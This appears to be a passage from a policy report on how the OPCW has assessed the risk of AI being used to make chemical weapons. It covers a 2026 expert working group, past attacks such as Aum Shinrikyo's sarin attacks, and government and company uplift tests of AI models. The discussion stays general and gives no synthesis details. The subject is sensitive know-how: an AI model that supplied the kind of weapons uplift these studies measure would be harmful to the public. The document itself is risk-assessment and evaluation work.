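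The largest event was the conference that Morocco and the OPCW held in Rabat from 22 to 24 October 2024, with a €65,000 contribution from Germany (OPCW, 2024). In the invitation, *Global Conference* (2024), the OPCW warned that new toxic substances created with AI could evade detection equipment and regulations, and that an AI-based cyberattack could disrupt a chemical plant. The invitation cited a report by a United Nations advisory body on AI, but not the drug company's experiment. The sessions covered AI in chemistry, its effects on the chemical industry, and terrorism and verification.

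The OPCW (2024) reported that 200 people attended the Rabat conference, including delegates from 46 member states, just under a quarter of the membership. Participants discussed better verification and safer chemical plants as well as misuse by terrorists, according to Barlaman Today's *Morocco hosts successfully first AI conference on chemical weapons treaty* (2024). The organisers aimed to improve understanding and publish the proceedings as a reference for later discussions, so the conference was unlikely to produce new rules.

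The programme did not include an experiment by the OPCW itself. At the board's May session, its chairman, Günter Povoden, suggested "red-teaming" new technologies, which means having specialists play the attacker to find out what a technology can and can't do. Cormac O'Reilly, the Secretariat official who had just briefed the board on terrorism, agreed that this could be valuable, but there were no immediate plans to do it.

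## What expert review, past attacks and tests of AI models show

Arias left the detailed study of AI to the working group he created in December 2024. Its 15 members, from 14 countries, came from the Scientific Advisory Board, universities and the technology and chemical industries. They had one year, 2025, to do the work and met in full three times, twice in The Hague and once in Shanghai. The European Union and the United States helped pay for the work and China hosted the Shanghai meeting, so governments that often disagree in the OPCW all contributed.

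The group's report, the OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), reviews what others have found. The 15 members heard 26 presentations, half of them from invited experts, and read the scientific literature, but ran no experiments. They agreed their findings by consensus, which makes an eccentric finding unlikely but also encourages cautious wording. Many of the findings are about what AI "may" or "could" do.

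### What the working group found

The group concluded that retrosynthesis software lowers the technical barriers to planning a synthesis and shortens the search for a workable route. It thought people could misuse the same tools to design or modify toxic chemicals faster and with less expertise.

These findings are about design and planning, and the evidence for them is indirect. The group relied on reviews and papers about software for ordinary chemistry, and its chapter on synthesis describes no trial of planning software on a warfare agent. Coley had told the 2022 workshop that such software had difficulty with nerve agents, and the group did not establish whether it still does. The group also cited an article on AI and synthetic biology, not chemistry, for two of its four signs of chemical misuse and for the idea that AI and automation may "deskill" complicated laboratory work.

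The group's other main finding concerned the remotely run cloud laboratories that Arias had mentioned in Brussels, and self-driving laboratories, where software uses each result to select the next experiment. The group cited a 2025 study by RAND, an American policy institute, that counted 15 organisations with cloud laboratories. Someone who combined planning software with such a service could in principle have a complex molecule made without handling any ingredients or equipment. The group warned that controls based on purchases of chemicals and equipment might then give "only a partial picture".

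That weakness in the controls is real but easy to overstate. Although a cloud laboratory hides the customer from suppliers, the company running it still buys the chemicals and is subject to national law. It can also read the customer's instructions before a robot follows them, a check that a poisoner working alone in a garage wouldn't face. The danger comes from a provider that doesn't check, so the group favoured checks on customers and their requests. One review it cited found the security concerns manageable, provided that laboratories act early, keep a person accountable and protect their computers.

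The group described the 2022 drug-discovery experiment more carefully than Arias had, writing only of molecules "predicted to have very high toxicity". The group concluded from the experiment that AI can, in some configurations, reduce the expertise needed to search for dangerous molecules. This is fair if it means that a drug company's scientists needed no background in weapons. But the group also wrote that public tools make such searches increasingly feasible for people "with limited formal chemistry training". The experiment can't support that, because specialists ran it with their own company's software.

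The group was more hopeful about detection. Laboratories usually identify a substance by comparing its spectrum with a library of known ones, which fails if nobody has recorded the substance's spectrum. AI can predict the spectra of molecules that nobody has made, so investigators might recognise a new agent the first time someone used it. If that works, using an unlisted agent would give an attacker less protection from discovery than Arias feared. The group added that an attacker might design a molecule to fool detectors that rely on AI.

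### The recommendations

Many of the 16 recommendations concern the OPCW's own use of AI. The group wanted the Secretariat to hire data scientists and software engineers, digitise members' declarations so software can search them for anomalies, train inspectors in simulated chemical plants and build a secure chatbot for its staff. These steps could improve inspections, but most would do little to stop anyone from misusing AI.

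The proposals on misuse depend heavily on people outside the OPCW. The Secretariat would keep an up-to-date list of vendors of synthesis-planning software, paying special attention to products that anyone can use without an identity check, and would encourage the vendors to take precautions. It could not require them to do so because, as the group acknowledged, the OPCW has no mandate to govern the misuse of AI.

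The OPCW would also draw up a list of warning signs for national authorities. The group's examples include unusual patterns of questions put to synthesis software, sensitive requests made anonymously, and people acquiring toxic chemicals without a legitimate reason. Police or customs officers might notice the last of these. Usually only the company that runs the software can see the questions, and no company sees them when people run open-source tools on their own computers. So the list would help governments mainly where companies look for the signs and report them.

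One recommendation comes close to testing Arias's warning. The group asked the Secretariat to explore using AI to map molecules that resemble known agents and to look for new routes to those agents, particularly routes that use unlisted chemicals. The search would show whether the software can at least propose such routes. Because it would also reveal gaps in the controls, the Secretariat would have to guard the results closely, and outsiders might never learn them.

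### What became of the report

The OPCW's *Scientific Advisory Board* page dates the report 3 March 2026. A week later, Arias told the Council that the board still had to adopt the report and that he would then have to endorse it, according to the OPCW text of his statement. The OPCW's *Summary of the Third Meeting* (2025) lists a board session for 5 to 8 May. The OPCW does not appear to have announced the report's adoption or endorsement since Arias's statement. Without these steps, the report is the advice of 15 experts and does not commit the board or the Director-General to anything.

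In their briefing on the working group's report, *Temporary Working Group on Artificial Intelligence*, Hotchkiss and Mousannif (2026) described the analysis as "policy-neutral" and said that political considerations were for the Director-General and the member states. The member states' response at the March Council session was limited. Attas (2026), in *Statement of the European Union*, welcomed the work of the board and the Secretariat on AI. India (2026) took note of the recommendations, which in diplomatic language falls short of supporting them.

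The OPCW then devoted its annual Seoul workshop on the peaceful uses of chemistry to AI for the first time, according to Indian Chemical News' *AI reshapes future of chemistry as global experts gather in Seoul* (2026). On 1 September, a four-day international workshop on AI and chemical safety opened in Hangzhou, China. Xie Yuansheng, a Chinese vice minister of industry and information technology, said there that China was ready to help develop AI "public goods" that would serve the ban on chemical weapons, and to help developing countries catch up in digital skills, according to *China to promote intl cooperation in creating AI public goods* (2026). His offer fits the group's proposal to pair countries advanced in AI with those that are not, but it has less to do with preventing misuse.

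Dallafior had replaced Arias by then. If he left without endorsing the report, she now decides whether to endorse it. She also has the harder decision of which recommendations to carry out, and she can't hire specialists or build new systems on any significant scale unless the member states approve the money.

### Aum Shinrikyo, Marea and a student's drone

The working group was looking ahead, but past cases give a rough idea of the obstacles attackers faced without AI, since none of those described here is known to have used it.

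Aum Shinrikyo had money, thousands of followers and university-trained chemists, advantages that few terrorist groups can match. Its sarin attacks killed eight people in Matsumoto, Japan, in 1994 and 14 on the Tokyo subway in 1995, including one victim who died in 2020, and injured thousands more. But the cult fell far short of its own plans. It built a plant to produce sarin on a much larger scale, but the plant never worked as intended. Its chemists rushed the batch for the subway because the leaders expected a police raid, and the resulting sarin was impure.

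The cult had little trouble choosing a chemical, since sarin had been known for more than fifty years, so software that designs new molecules would have helped it little. Advice on why its plant kept failing might have helped much more, and a general-purpose chatbot can at least attempt to give such advice. Richard Danzig and colleagues interviewed imprisoned members for a 2011 study published by the Center for a New American Security, a research institute. They concluded that chemical weapons seem more accessible to terrorists than biological ones, which the cult had also tried and failed to make.

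Islamic State, unlike Aum, held territory. OPCW investigators concluded in February 2024 that the group had attacked the Syrian town of Marea with sulfur mustard, an agent from the First World War, on 1 September 2015. At the time it controlled cities with laboratories and industrial sites, and its recruits included people with experience of Iraq's former weapons programme, who could work without fear of the local police. The United States military announced in January 2015 that an air strike had killed one of the group's chemical weapons specialists, but the attack on Marea still happened about seven months later. An organisation that holds territory can survive the loss of an expert, which a small cell probably can't.

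A British engineering doctoral student at the University of Birmingham built a drone for Islamic State with no organisation to help him. A jury convicted him in September 2023 of preparing terrorist acts. Prosecutors said the drone was meant to carry a bomb or a chemical weapon. His training helped him with the drone, but he is not known to have made any chemical, and the police arrested him before he could send the drone anywhere. He already possessed written recipes, the kind of help that AI can most easily give.

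Any trouble the attackers had in these three cases came from production, organisation and the police. None of them needed a new molecule. But three cases are very few, and they leave out the people for whom AI might matter most. Investigators hear about groups that attack and individuals who get caught, but people who give up on making a poison because they lack the knowledge usually leave no record. Lack of knowledge was therefore probably an obstacle more often than the known cases suggest.

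### Tests of general AI models

Governments and AI companies have tried to measure the value of such knowledge more directly. They test a model's knowledge by asking it expert questions and marking its answers, or they give people a task, let only some of them use AI, and compare the results. The comparisons are slower and more expensive than the question tests, but they show whether people get further with AI's help.

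The British government's AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that the best AI models had overtaken PhD-level scientists on its biology questions, with chemistry not far behind. The second International AI Safety Report, which an international group of experts led by Yoshua Bengio published in February 2026, concluded that general-purpose AI can provide information useful for making chemical and biological weapons, including expert-quality laboratory instructions. The experts added that it was still difficult to judge how far material obstacles hold people back.

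Anthropic in May 2025 and OpenAI in July 2025 each released a model with stricter safeguards because they could not rule out that it would help a person with basic training make a weapon. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that its model could do so. The precautions were sensible, but the companies' inability to rule out the risk reflects the limits of their tests and is not a finding that the models do help.

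The decisions also provide little information about chemistry. OpenAI assesses biological and chemical risk in one category, but most of the tests it published for that model were biological. Anthropic wrote that it had run no specific chemical tests of its own because it prioritized biological risks.

The main comparisons with human participants also concern biology, and their results depend on the task. In a trial that Anthropic reported in May 2025, people wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon, and those who had its model scored about two and a half times as high as those who had only the internet. The AI Security Institute found that AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for a virology task.

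A randomised laboratory trial, run in mid-2025 and published in February 2026, produced a much weaker result. In it, 153 novices attempted a series of standard virology tasks. About 5% of those with AI completed the core tasks, compared with almost 7% of those with only the internet, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, so the trial does not rule out a modest benefit. The models available now are also considerably stronger than those tested.

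It is uncertain how far these results apply to chemical weapons. A virus multiplies by itself, whereas someone making a chemical weapon has to produce all of it, so practical skill and equipment matter more. But Aum made sarin and failed with biological weapons, so advice that was not enough for a virus might be enough for a simpler chemical task. No public trial seems to settle the question. A trial realistic enough to be informative would be hard to run safely, and its organisers would have to stay well within the Convention.

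### Where the evidence conflicts

The working group expected AI and automation to reduce the need for practical skill, but the novices in the laboratory trial mostly failed even with AI. Aum's experience is closer to the trial, since its trained chemists could not get their plant to work as planned. However, the novices used a chatbot and did the work by hand, while the group was also considering robots. Both could be right if automated laboratories supply the skill that written advice does not. How much skill they would supply to an outsider depends on the machines and the provider's checks, which neither the cases nor the chatbot trials tested.

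There is less disagreement about planning. The working group thought that software makes planning easier, and people in the biological studies wrote better plans with AI. The past cases don't contradict this, but they make it less alarming. The attackers already had a known chemical in mind, and having a plan did not get them past the remaining obstacles.

Little of this evidence concerns governments. The working group wrote of "malicious actors" without saying whether it meant terrorists or states. The trials recruited novices, and the cases involve a cult, an insurgent group and a student. Neither the trials nor the cases show how much AI would help a state with its own chemists and plants to find an unlisted agent or a route around the schedules.
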